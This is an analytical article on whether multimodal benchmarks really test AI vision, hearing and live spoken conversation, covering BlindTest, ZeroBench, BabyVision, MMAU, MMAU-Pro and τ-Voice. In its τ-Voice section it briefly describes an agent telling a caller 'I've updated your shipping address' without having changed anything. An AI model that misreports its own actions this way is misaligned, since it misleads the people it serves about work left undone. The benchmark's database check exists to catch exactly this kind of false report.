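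Bad prompts probably don't explain the BlindTest scores. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step did not raise them, and the same prompts worked well once the shapes were further apart. Models that reason at length did no better. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 71.6%, compared with 72.8% for the regular version.

The objection applies more strongly to BLINK, where many questions depend on small circles drawn on the photo. GPT-4 did better with red circles than with gray ones, and the best size varied by task. Fu and colleagues examined 140 of GPT-4's errors and found that it had described the circle as being in the wrong place in 20% of them. It may therefore have failed some questions about depth or matching points because it didn't locate the circle correctly.

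The models' vision encoders may also have captured the right information, which the language models then failed to use. The probes support this for crossing lines and pairs of circles. A wrong answer is equally useless to someone reading a map with the model's help, whichever part failed. Developers need to know which part it was, because a better encoder won't help much if the language model already fails to use information it receives.

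### Harder puzzles and children's tests

*BlindTest* and *BLINK* quickly became outdated as measures of the best models, and researchers built harder tests. *ZeroBench*, released in early 2025, has 100 questions about complicated images. In one, the model is shown a menu from an awkward angle and must work out the total price of ordering every item once. All 20 models tested at release scored 0% on their first attempts.

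That zero is not very informative on its own, because ZeroBench's designers selected questions that the models of the time could not answer. The questions also have several steps. ZeroBench breaks them into 334 subquestions, about 3.4 per question, and the best model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 24% of these. If a model gets each step right 24% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete three or four in a row about 1% of the time. A model that could read part of each image would therefore be expected to score near zero.

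Over the following year, the best result rose to 19% of questions answered correctly at least once in five attempts, but only 6% were answered correctly all five times. Most of the remaining failures involved counting objects or recognizing details. Yuan and colleagues' audit put ZeroBench in its visual logic group and found that group to be the weakest area, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 40%.

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple visual tasks. They based the 388 questions on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development, and avoided images that require reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults took the whole test. The models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

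| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow curves through crossings | 100% | 83% | 56% | 0% |
| Match the two ends of tangled lines | 90% | 13% | 32% | 9% |
| Find the odd one out | 88% | 56% | 9% | 0% |
| Count stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 21% | 16% | 9% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 68% | 68% | 19% |
| All 22 tasks | 94% | 50% | 34% | 14% |

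Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, above the range for college seniors. The tasks average only about 18 questions each, so small differences within a row mean little, but the gap between models and adults is far too large to be due to chance.

Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a shorter version with 20 questions. According to the chart in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, three-year-olds scored about 40%, six-year-olds 65% and twelve-year-olds 88%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 45% and GPT-5.2 about 20%. Gemini's lead over the three-year-olds is one question, and all 80 children came from one school population, so these scores can't reliably establish a model's "visual age".

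Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they translate shapes into words. In one puzzle, winding lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three colored bins. A person would follow the cup's line with a finger. Gemini 3 Pro described the line in detail ("curves down", "runs along the bottom"), but switched to another line at a crossing and ended at the wrong bin.

It is doubtful that language is the whole problem, because models that answer by drawing also do poorly. Three image generators attempted 280 of the puzzles. The best, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18%, and none solved a single maze. However, these were different models from the ones that answered in words, and they may have known the route but drawn it badly.

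### Which failures remain in 2026?

The best models have largely overcome some of the failures of 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% on a test with crossing curves, which would have been out of reach for the models that could barely count the crossings of two lines, although the tests differ. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that in a hands-on comparison from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that had defeated the top models of 2025, while Google's Gemini models did not. Until recently, leading models struggled to read an analog clock or count the items in a picture.

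In the same comparison, both models reasoned about geometry at the level of young children. In BabyVision's January results, models failed most persistently at counting partly hidden blocks, matching nearly identical shapes and following one line through a tangle or a maze. No model got more than about a third of the questions right in block counting, shape matching or matching line ends. Those scores predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which may have narrowed the gaps.

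Longer reasoning has helped only somewhat. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% on BabyVision with extended reasoning and 19.5% without it. This is likely because the reasoning still depends on what the model first perceived, as *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a later visual reasoning benchmark, suggests. If the model starts with the wrong number of blocks, for example, careful arithmetic won't correct the count.

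### Zooming and cropping with code

Many models can now write code that crops, enlarges or measures an image. This has mostly worked around their weak perception without fixing it. Cropping restores details lost when software shrank a large scan. But models did little better on BlindTest's larger images, and after enlarging two rings, a model still has to judge whether they overlap.

Code can also replace the visual judgment altogether. A program can find the centers of two circles of radius r and calculate the distance d between them. The circles overlap if

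d < 2r

and the model never has to judge the gap by eye. Specialized vision software can do the same for photographs. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, a program built to estimate depth chose the closer point 97.6% of the time, against 59.7% for GPT-4 with vision. A model that called such a program would get a much better score with the same eyesight, which is one reason why scores with and without tools are hard to compare.

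The workaround is most reliable on clean drawings, where a program can find exact edges. *BLINK-Twice* proposes that future models return to the image repeatedly as they reason. That would come closer to fixing the underlying problem, because the model could look again at the gap, the crossing or the hidden block once it had identified what the question was about.

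## Do audio benchmarks test hearing?

Audio benchmarks test hearing only in part. Some are written tests read aloud by a synthetic voice, and a system that works from a transcript can do as well on them as a model that processes the sound. Others use recordings of speech, noises and music, which a transcript can't replace. But on three of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, open models kept 60% to 72% of their scores without the recordings, or 29% to 45% after correction for guessing.

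### Written tests read aloud

In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's spoken abilities by having a speech generator called Voice Engine read written tests aloud, then scoring the words of the replies. OpenAI described three limits of this method.

First, some text is hard to read aloud. "X plus one over two" can mean (x + 1)/2 or x + 1/2, and computer code depends on symbols and spacing that a voice can't convey. OpenAI left out such tasks or rewrote the text first, reasoning that users were unlikely to dictate equations or code. Second, synthetic speech may not resemble the speech of real users. Third, a transcript of the reply contains only words, so GPT-4o could have answered in the wrong voice or added sound effects and still received full credit.

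OpenAI checked one part of the second problem, accents. It compared GPT-4o's performance on four tasks using three of OpenAI's preset voices and 27 English voice samples by speakers from many countries. The tasks were TriviaQA (general knowledge), 12 subjects from MMLU, and HellaSwag and LAMBADA (both continuing a text). GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices on all four.

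However, Voice Engine imitated the 27 speakers from their samples instead of having them read the questions, and an imitation may soften an accent. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested voice assistants with both real and synthetic accents. Indian and Philippine accents lowered scores, and the effect was larger with real speakers. OpenAI's result may therefore be too favorable, although Voice Engine could reproduce accents better than the generators used in *VoiceBench*.

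### When a transcript is enough

VoiceBench consists mostly of written questions converted to speech, and it leaves out most mathematics and programming. It scores the text of the replies because some of the assistants could not produce speech. GPT-4o's audio version scored 86.4 out of 100 overall. A cascade, in which Whisper transcribed the question and the text version of GPT-4o answered it, scored 87.2. The language model in the cascade received only the transcript, so a model can score high on VoiceBench without detecting tone, background noise or who is speaking.

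The benchmark did show how much worse some open models performed when questions were spoken. VITA scored 75.4 on typed questions and 34.7 when the same questions were spoken. LLaMA-Omni, which combines Whisper's speech encoder with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, scored 37.5 on spoken questions. The same language model scored 79.1 when Whisper first transcribed the questions into text.

Clean synthetic speech can make scores misleadingly high. One part of VoiceBench has 200 questions that people recorded on their own devices. All six systems tested scored higher when a synthetic voice read the same questions. VITA improved from 2.15 to 3.21 on a five-point scale, while the others gained at most 0.21 points. Mispronounced words, such as "phenomemon", also lowered the average score by 20%, and self-corrections, such as changing "nocebo" to "placebo", lowered it by 13%.

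Big Bench Audio, which Artificial Analysis released in December 2024, tests reasoning. It has 1,000 questions in 23 synthetic voices, and a typical one lists some fruits and asks for the total. According to Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when both question and answer were text. It scored 74% when the questions were typed and the answers spoken, and 66% when both were spoken.

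GPT-4o's score fell from 92% to 66%, and most of that 26-point loss appeared before it had to listen to anything. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the 92% came from the ordinary GPT-4o of August and the 66% from a separate version for live speech. Three of the four question types have only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 37.5%, and the 66% becomes about 46% after correcting for guessing. A pipeline of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech generator scored only slightly lower than GPT-4o did with text.

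Big Bench Audio still makes up a quarter of Artificial Analysis' index for models that take in and produce speech, according to the firm's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Customer service calls with a simulated caller make up another quarter, and live conversations with people make up the remaining half. Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning, may no longer separate the best models, since Wizwand's results page *Complex Multi-step Logical Reasoning on Big Bench Audio* listed Gemini 3 Pro at 99.4% in April 2026.

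### Questions about recordings

Other researchers started from recordings and wrote questions about them. *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) takes its recordings from 13 existing collections of speech, music and environmental sounds. Experts wrote the questions, GPT-4 added wrong options, and experts reviewed the results. A model might have to work out which speaker plays which role, or where the mood of a conversation changes.

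| Benchmark | Released | Items | Average clip | Recordings | Chance level | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | October 2024 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | Existing collections | 26% | 82% |
| MMAR | May 2025 | 1,000 | 20 seconds | Internet videos | 29% | — |
| MMAU-Pro | August 2025 | 5,305 | 124 seconds | Mostly newly collected | 23% | 78% |

*MMAR* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) takes its clips from internet videos because audio models may have trained on the well-known collections. Many of the clips mix speech with music or other sounds. In one item on the benchmark's Hugging Face page, the model has to identify whether a sound comes from an owl, a robot, a rooster or a parrot. The correct answer is the parrot, and nothing in the wording favors it.

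*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) added recordings of up to ten minutes, questions about several clips at once and questions about where a sound comes from. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score at release, 59.2%. It scored 36.3% on the questions about location and direction, compared with 88.2% for people and 21.2% for guessing. The recordings for these questions have separate channels for the left and right ear. Google's software normally merges the channels, and if it did so here, Gemini had no differences between them to use.

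Testing a text-only model on captions and transcripts gives some idea of how much each benchmark depends on the sound itself. On MMAU, GPT-4o scored 58.7% this way, more than any model that received the audio. The best of those, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 53.0%. Qwen2-Audio, which had written the captions, scored 52.5% when it answered the questions itself. On MMAU-Pro, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 35.3% from captions and transcripts, and its audio version scored 52.5%. This is good evidence that MMAU-Pro requires details that a general description leaves out.

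The errors on MMAU also suggest that models had trouble hearing the audio. Sakshi and colleagues classified 500 errors from each of two models and attributed 64% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's to perception and 11% to reasoning. In a similar analysis of GPT-4 with vision on MMMU, only 35% of the errors were attributed to perception.

MMAU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, with the aim of making it harder to answer by elimination. The extra options are useful because they reduce lucky guesses, but there is no sign that they make the questions harder. Kumar and colleagues tried 177 questions with three options and again with ten. The score of Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, fell from 51.4% to 37.8%, and they concluded that the longer list was much more challenging. But the chance level also fell, from 33.3% to 10%. Corrected for guessing, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 27% with three options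 and 31% with ten, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose from 15% to 32%.

### Scores without the recording

One MMAU question asks for the source of "the moo sound". Anyone who knows the word "moo" can answer it without the recording. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models could answer questions from MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro without the recording. They tested eight open models with the audio, without it, and with only a fragment of it. They also gave the questions to the language model each audio model was built from.

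Their main measure is the text-prior rate, the counterpart of the mirage score for images:

text-prior rate = accuracy without audio / accuracy with audio

Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% on MMAU with the audio and 60.9% without it, so it kept 81% of its score. On average, the eight models kept 65% of their score on MMAU, 60% on MMAR and 72% on the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro.

Like the mirage score, these rates include lucky guesses. The last column below subtracts the 25% chance level from both MMAU scores before dividing. For Audio Flamingo 3, this gives (60.9 − 25) / (75.0 − 25), or 72%.

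| Model on MMAU | Original language model | Without audio | With audio | Text-prior rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 45.5% | 60.9% | 75.0% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Omni, Thinking | 38.6% | 55.8% | 76.2% | 73% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Omni, Instruct | 50.8% | 56.6% | 77.4% | 73% | 60% |
| Voxtral Mini | 23.0% | 39.6% | 55.9% | 71% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.5% | 48.7% | 74.8% | 65% | 48% |
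| Qwen2-Audio | 38.5% | 38.3% | 63.9% | 60% | 34% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 28.9% | 29.0% | 60.4% | 48% | 11% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 28.4% | 28.1% | 65.2% | 43% | 8% |
| Average | 37.4% | 44.6% | 68.6% | 65% | 45% |

The problem remains after the correction, but it is smaller and varies much more between models. Without the recordings, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored little better than chance on MMAU, so nearly all of its above-chance score came from sound. On average, models kept 42% of their above-chance score without the recordings on MMAU-Pro and 29% on MMAR. The MMAR figure may be too high because Foo and colleagues used a chance level of 25%, although some MMAR questions have only two or three options. Ma and colleagues put the chance level at 29.3%, which would lower the figure to 18%.

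The results also suggest that a higher MMAU score doesn't necessarily mean better hearing. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 10 points higher than DeSTA2.5-Audio with the recordings, but the recordings added only 14 points to Audio Flamingo 3's score, compared with 37 to DeSTA2.5-Audio's. This doesn't prove that DeSTA2.5-Audio hears better, because a model that listens carefully may gain nothing from a recording if it could also answer the question from the text. But someone choosing a model to monitor machine noises, where no question or list of options gives a hint, should not rely on the MMAU ranking alone.

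Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B were built from the same language model, which scored 45.5% on MMAU. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored about 3 points higher than the language model, and Audio Flamingo 3 about 15 points higher. Training on audio had made Audio Flamingo 3 much better at answering these questions without audio. Two of MMAU's creators, Kumar and Ghosh, also helped to develop Audio Flamingo 3, so the model's training questions may resemble the benchmark's in style, but Foo and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

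Scores also depended on how the researchers graded the answers. Many benchmarks use string matching, in which a program looks for the exact text of an option in the reply, so a correct answer such as "It's the bird, the second one" may get no credit. On 185 MMAU and MMAR replies whose format caused difficulty, string matching agreed with human graders 26.0% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, agreed with them 97.2% of the time. The 26.0% applies only to these difficult replies. Foo and colleagues used a program to extract the easy answers and passed the rest to the judge.

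All eight models were open, and the largest had 30 billion parameters. The leading closed models might depend less on the text because they process audio better, but they might also answer more questions from the text alone because they have broader knowledge. Within the Qwen family, the 30-billion-parameter Instruct model scored higher on the text alone than the smaller models.

### Why the benchmarks' own checks looked better

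The MMAU and MMAU-Pro papers had already tested whether models used the audio, by replacing the recordings with random noise. On MMAU, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell sharply, while the scores of two open models, MuLLaMa and SALMONN, hardly changed. On MMAU-Pro, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 52.2% to 30.6%, but Audio Flamingo 3 fell only from 51.7% to 47.2%. The MMAU-Pro paper concluded that the wording of its questions contained few clues, which is hard to reconcile with Audio Flamingo 3's result.

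Noise is also a poor substitute for missing audio, because it can make a model worse at guessing from the text. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 39.3% with no audio in Foo and colleagues' test, almost 9 points more than with noise, though the two studies scored slightly different sets of questions. Silence can also interfere with the answers, so Foo and colleagues removed the audio entirely.

Kumar and colleagues' second argument was that five language models given only the questions and options scored 16% to 33% on MMAU-Pro, mostly lower than on older benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's 16% is below the 23.4% expected from random guessing, so it probably reflects refusals or answers that the scoring method misread. In Foo and colleagues' test, the same model scored 31.2% on the multiple-choice questions.

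One experiment in the MMAU-Pro paper suggests that wording affects scores. When other language models rephrased the questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score rose from 43.4% to 48.6%, although the recordings stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues think the new wording contained stronger hints, but it may also just have been easier to understand.

MMAU-Pro is meant to measure how well models understand sound, but the audio improved scores much more on some types of question than on others. On questions about spoken recordings, the eight models in Foo and colleagues' study averaged 57.6% with the audio and 33.0% without it. On 1,047 questions about environmental sounds, they averaged 44.5% with the audio and 41.6% without it, a difference of less than 3 points. On open-ended questions, the models did slightly better without the audio. The audio may have interfered with the models' ability to answer,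 or the small language model that graded these answers may have scored fluent guesses too highly.

### How much of each clip do models need?

Foo and colleagues called an item "audio-needed" if the model answered it correctly with the full recording and incorrectly without it. Between 22% and 30% of items met this condition. They also cut every recording into two, three, four or five equal pieces and asked the question again about each piece. For only 3.0% to 4.2% of the audio-needed items, no single piece led to the correct answer, so these items seemed to require the whole clip.

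On MMAU, that is about 12 questions in 1,000. Many recordings in these benchmarks last only 10 or 20 seconds, and a single bark can identify a dog. But the share was also 4.0% on MMAU-Pro, whose recordings are much longer and whose creators wanted to test understanding of whole scenes.

The method exaggerates how often a fragment is enough, because each piece gives the model another chance to guess. Suppose that a four-option question really does require the whole clip and the model guesses separately for each piece. The chance that at least one guess is right is

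1 − 0.75² = 44% with two pieces

1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% with five pieces

Foo and colleagues do not say how many pieces they used for the count. If they used five, a measured share of 4% would correspond to a true share of about 17% (0.04 / 0.75⁵), and with two pieces to about 7%. If one success among all 14 pieces was enough, the count would be almost uninformative. Real models guess less randomly than this calculation assumes, often repeating the same wrong answer, so the true share is probably closer to the published one than these figures suggest.

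A second measure in the study avoids this problem by averaging the scores of all the pieces. The models scored 68.3% on MMAU's questions about sounds with half of the recording, against 72.8% with all of it. Scores on music fell from 65.9% to 64.6%. Scores on speech fell more, from 67.2% to 57.5%, as expected if the answer is sometimes in the half that the model didn't get. The main conclusion therefore still holds for sounds and music, where a few seconds usually contain enough to answer the question.

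### Heartbeats, coughs and consultations

Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues (2026) report in *MedMosaic* that models score much lower without the audio. Their benchmark has 46,701 questions about heart, lung and cough sounds and about conversations between doctors and patients, some of them synthetic. Most questions have ten options, so guessing adds little to the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.5% with the recordings and 38.1% without them.

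As a share of the original score, however, the loss is no greater than in Foo and colleagues' study. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 63% of its score, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 72% (30.8% against 42.8%) and Audio Flamingo 3 87% (21.0% against 24.1%). Correcting for guessing lowers Gemini's share only to about 57%. Rajgarhia and colleagues are right that a high score on the benchmark requires audio, but a good part of the ordinary score doesn't depend on audio. Gemini's result also shows that a leading closed model of 2025 could earn much of its score from the text alone.

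The benchmark tests hearing much better with speech than with heart and lung sounds. On questions about short spoken recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 52.7% with the recording and 11.5% without it, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But it scored higher without the recording on heart sounds (42.5% against 33.8%) and much higher on lung sounds (63.3% against 36.6%). The questions or options must reveal many of the answers if a model can score 63% on ten-option questions about sounds it never received, so a hospital could not use the lung scores to judge whether a model can recognize a wheeze.

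Some of these weaknesses may come from how the questions were written. Gemini 3 Flash produced both the questions and the reference answers. Two healthcare professionals checked a sample of 145, accepting 72% without changes, asking for minor revisions to 23% and rejecting 5%. They judged clinical accuracy, not whether a model could guess the answers. Wrong answers to the open-ended questions could also earn partial credit for being clear and relevant, because GPT-5.1 gave equal weight to correctness, relevance, completeness and clarity.

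### When the text and the music disagree

A model that scores high without audio may still use the audio when it has it. *Don't CLAP* (2026) examined this more directly by comparing Qwen2-Audio's accuracy with and without music. The model had to choose which of two captions fit a recording, for example by deciding which instrument played the lead or started first. It chose correctly 64.4% of the time from the captions alone and 68.1% with the music. Guessing would score 50%, so the captions alone accounted for about 80% of its above-chance accuracy.

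The researchers then grouped the pairs by whether the model had chosen correctly without the music. On questions about the lead instrument, the model kept a correct choice 86% of the time after it received the recording but corrected a wrong one only 42% of the time, so it usually stayed with its earlier choice. On questions about timbre, the characteristic sound of an instrument, the earlier choice made almost no difference, but adding the music lowered the overall score from 68.2% to 63.9%. These results come from one 2024 model, and newer ones may correct themselves more often.

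MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro remain in common use. *AudioRSI* (October 2026), a paper on models that improve by criticizing their own answers, used all three, with MMAU as its primary test. Foo and colleagues recommend that developers report scores on these benchmarks with and without the audio. If a new training method adds five points in both conditions, the model has probably become better at answering questions, and its hearing may not have improved.

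## How is a live spoken conversation scored?

Tests of live conversation measure whether a voice agent completes the caller's task and whether it speaks and stays silent at the right moments. In τ-Voice, a benchmark from March 2026, voice agents from three vendors completed 31% to 51% of customer-service tasks on clean audio, and 26% to 38% with noise, accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the models rather than from speech itself.

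### What single questions leave out

A test such as Big Bench Audio plays one finished recording and scores one answer. On a phone call, nobody marks the end of the caller's turn. A caller may read out half an order number and pause to look for the rest, and the agent has to decide whether to answer. If it always waits two seconds, it will rarely cut anyone off, but every reply will feel slow. The agent also has to keep talking when the caller says "mm-hmm", stop when the caller objects, and ignore a cough or a television. Accents, street noise and poor phone lines make all of this harder.

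*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns several of these skills into pass-or-fail rules. One test inserts 1.5 seconds of silence into the middle of a sentence, and a system fails if it starts a word during the gap. In another, the reply must begin between 50 milliseconds before and 2.5 seconds after the end of the user's last word. The paper cites a study in which human speakers began replying a median of 151 milliseconds before the other person had finished, so at least half of those replies would fail for starting too early.

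The score also depends on where the tester measures the timing. OpenAI's GPT-Live passed 86% of the timing tests when the researchers measured its speech as it reached the user, but only 56% after they subtracted a network delay of about 1.5 seconds. A delay can raise the score by hiding replies that start too early. If a system wrongly starts to answer half a second into a 1.5-second pause, a 1.5-second delay pushes its first word past the end of the pause, and the system passes. The 56% is therefore a better measure of the model's own timing, although users hear the delayed speech that scored 86%.

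### A simulated customer on the phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests both conversational timing and the ability to complete customer-service tasks. Most of the team works at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. They took 278 tasks from an existing text benchmark (114 in retail, 114 in telecom and 50 for an airline) and replaced the typing customer with a simulated caller.

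In one retail task, the caller, Mei Patel, wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for the one with the fewest pieces, and she may have mistyped her address. In her script, she can't remember her email address, so the agent has to identify her by name and zip code. The agent has the store's rules and tools to look up and change orders.

GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, including fillers such as "um", and a speech generator speaks them. Software can add background noise and reduces the sound to telephone quality. The caller and the agent then exchange audio in 200-millisecond steps. Each side sends sound or silence in every step, so both can talk at once. The simulation doesn't have to run in real time, so GPT-4.1 can take as long as it needs to decide what the caller does next. The caller usually waits for one second of silence before replying. While the agent is talking, a language model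 checks every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm".

After the call, a program compares the final state of the store's database with the correct one. The comparison catches failures that a listener would miss, such as a call in which the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having changed anything. For some tasks, a language model also checks what the agent told the caller.

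Each agent attempted every task under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, never interrupted and called from a quiet place, though the audio still had telephone compression. The realistic condition used five other voices and added background noise, muffled speech, missing fragments of audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people.

### "Give me a moment"

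Ray and colleagues publish a timeline of Mei Patel's call with Google's Gemini Live under realistic conditions. At 77 seconds the agent begins, "To confirm, you want to exchange the puzzle". At 82 seconds Patel says "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent breaks off and answers, "Sure, take your time."

The benchmark counts this as an error because the agent should have ignored the remark. Such errors lower an agent's selectivity, which is the average of three shares:

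selectivity = (share of "mm-hmm"s ignored + share of coughs and similar sounds ignored + share of side remarks ignored) / 3

A human agent might well have made the same mistake. A caller who says "give me a moment" could be talking to the agent or to someone else, and if it's the agent, stopping is the polite response. Other side remarks in the benchmark, such as "I'm on the phone", are much clearer. A low selectivity score therefore partly reflects behavior that many callers wouldn't mind.

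The agent also made clearer errors in the same call. When the caller interrupted with "Jigsaw first", it stopped talking but said nothing for five seconds. Later it talked over her when she confirmed the order. It correctly kept talking through an "mm-hmm". The benchmark scores turn-taking separately from the task, so an agent can annoy the caller throughout and still pass the task.

### Three vendors with different weaknesses

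| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, clean | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| Tasks completed, realistic | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Retail tasks, clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Retail tasks, clean except for accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Average delay in replying or stopping | 1.14 s | 0.90 s | 1.15 s |
| Replied or stopped when it should | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| Interruptions by the agent, per caller turn | 21% | 14% | 84% |
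| Selectivity | 54% | 6% | 57% |

The last four rows come from realistic calls. OpenAI's 100% and 6% probably have the same cause. An agent that stops for almost any sound will always stop when a caller interrupts, but it will also stop for a cough. xAI's agent completed slightly more tasks than OpenAI's but interrupted callers nearly once per turn.

The accent results differ just as much. In retail, xAI's score fell 18 points with the new voices, OpenAI's fell 11 and Google's only 1. A company with many immigrant customers would want to know this, but the test changed more than the accent. The instructions for the Bengali caller also specified slow, distracted speech that sounds far away, and those for the Indian caller specified faint room noise. One of the five new voices was an 80-year-old American with no particular accent. xAI's agent may have struggled with distance or pace as well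 as pronunciation. Ray and colleagues call the accent findings indicative because the voices are synthetic.

Small differences between retail scores are also unreliable, because with 114 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points. xAI's agent scored four points higher when callers interrupted and made side remarks, but this is more likely due to chance than to the interruptions helping.

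To find out why agents failed, two people reviewed 91 failed calls. In tasks that text models had solved but most voice agents failed on clean audio, the reviewers attributed 79% of the failures to the agent and the rest to the simulated caller. Reasoning errors were the most common cause, ahead of misheard words. Many calls broke down at the identity check, which had to be passed before any later step, because agents got a name or an email address wrong even after the caller had spelled it.

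### How much of the gap comes from speech?

The headline comparison is between GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, and voice models that mostly don't. The gap between 85% and 51% therefore combines the effects of using speech and using a different model.

Ray and colleagues also give a text score for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length. It completed 54% of the tasks. With GPT-4.1 as a midpoint, the 34-point gap divides as follows:

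GPT-5 in text − GPT-4.1 in text = 85 − 54 = 31 points

GPT-4.1 in text − best voice agent on clean audio = 54 − 51 = 3 points

The 3-point gap is no more reliable than the 34-point gap as a measure of how much speech lowers scores. xAI's voice agent scored 28 points lower than GPT-4.1 in retail (48% against 76%) and 24 points higher in telecom (58% against 34%). Talking on the phone can't have made the telecom tasks easier, so the two models must differ in other ways, and their similar averages are partly a coincidence.

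The comparison between clean and realistic calls is more reliable because the same model does the same tasks in both. Noise, accents and interruptions together lower scores by 5 to 14 points. The comparison doesn't measure how much scores drop from text to clean speech.

Later results support the view that reasoning explains much of the gap. Sierra's spring 2026 update, *𝜏-voice*, reports that the best voice score rose from 38% to 67% in about two months, when xAI released a voice model that reasons. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* comes closer to a controlled test with GPT-Live-1, which passes difficult work to a separate model. GPT-Live-1 completed 74.5% of the τ-Voice tasks with GPT-6 Astra as that model and 59.3% with the smaller GPT-6 Sol. Astra also had a higher reasoning setting, and each version ran only once, but the 15-point difference is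 hard to attribute to speech because the voice model was the same in both cases.

Researchers could explain more of the gap by testing a cascade, in which GPT-5 sits between a speech recognizer and a speech generator and takes calls from the same simulated caller. GPT-5's text score minus its cascade score would show how many points it loses to speech, including misheard words and problems with turn-taking. If the cascade scored 75%, for example, speech would account for 10 of the 34 points, and the choice of model and the native design would account for the other 24. Separating those two would require a native voice model built from GPT-5. τ-Voice's software supports cascades, but Sierra had not published such a comparison by the time of its update.

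Other benchmarks have tested cascades, though not with matched language models. *EVA-Bench* (2026) compared 12 voice systems and found that the best cascade was about as accurate as the best native model. The native models gave callers a better experience, almost entirely because of turn-taking. In *InteractionBench*, a cascade with the small model GPT-4o mini scored highest of seven systems on spoken tasks (38 out of 50) but second-lowest on timing. A cascade built on a strong language model might therefore close much of the gap in completed tasks while still being unpleasant to talk to.

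### Why Phonic 1 leads an index but not the preference votes

Artificial Analysis launched its Speech to Speech Index in June 2026 and has changed its contents twice. The current version gives 25% of the weight each to Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, the preferences of people who talk to the models, and the models' success at tasks in those conversations. It covers only native models. The firm removed its separate test of pauses and interruptions in August, by which time most leading models scored above 90% on it.

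For the preference part, a participant receives a scenario, such as ordering two pizzas for less than $45, completes it in separate calls with two unnamed models, and must then pick one. Artificial Analysis converts the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The table shows the index's four leading vendors in mid-November 2026 and the model that participants liked most.

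| Model | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Preference (Elo) | Task success with people | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 | 98.9% | 79.9% | 1012 | 92.3% | 87.1 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 1059 | 94.8% | 86.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 90.1% | 74.5% | 1027 | 87.4% | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, Extended Thinking | 97.7% | 68.6% | 966 | 89.1% | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Minimal | 71.3% | 26.2% | 1089 | 74.6% | 64.2 |

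Phonic 1 had the highest index score but ranked only seventh in preference. This is possible because preference makes up just a quarter of the index, and the index compresses the differences between ratings. Artificial Analysis converts each Elo rating into the share of votes the model would be expected to win against a model rated 800:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

For Phonic 1, this gives an Arena Score of 77.2, and its index score is (98.9 + 79.9 + 77.2 + 92.3) / 4 = 87.1. The most preferred model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, has an Arena Score of about 84. Its lead over Phonic 1 in preference adds less than 2 points to its index score, while Phonic 1's lead on τ-Voice adds more than 13 points to its own.

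Phonic 1's 0.2-point lead over Grok Voice 3.0 is well within the margin of error. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from September, most Elo ratings had a margin of about 27 points in either direction. If Phonic 1's rating is similarly uncertain, it could just as easily be fifth or eighth. Even with a gap of 77 Elo points, about 39% of people would choose Phonic 1 over the favorite in a direct comparison.

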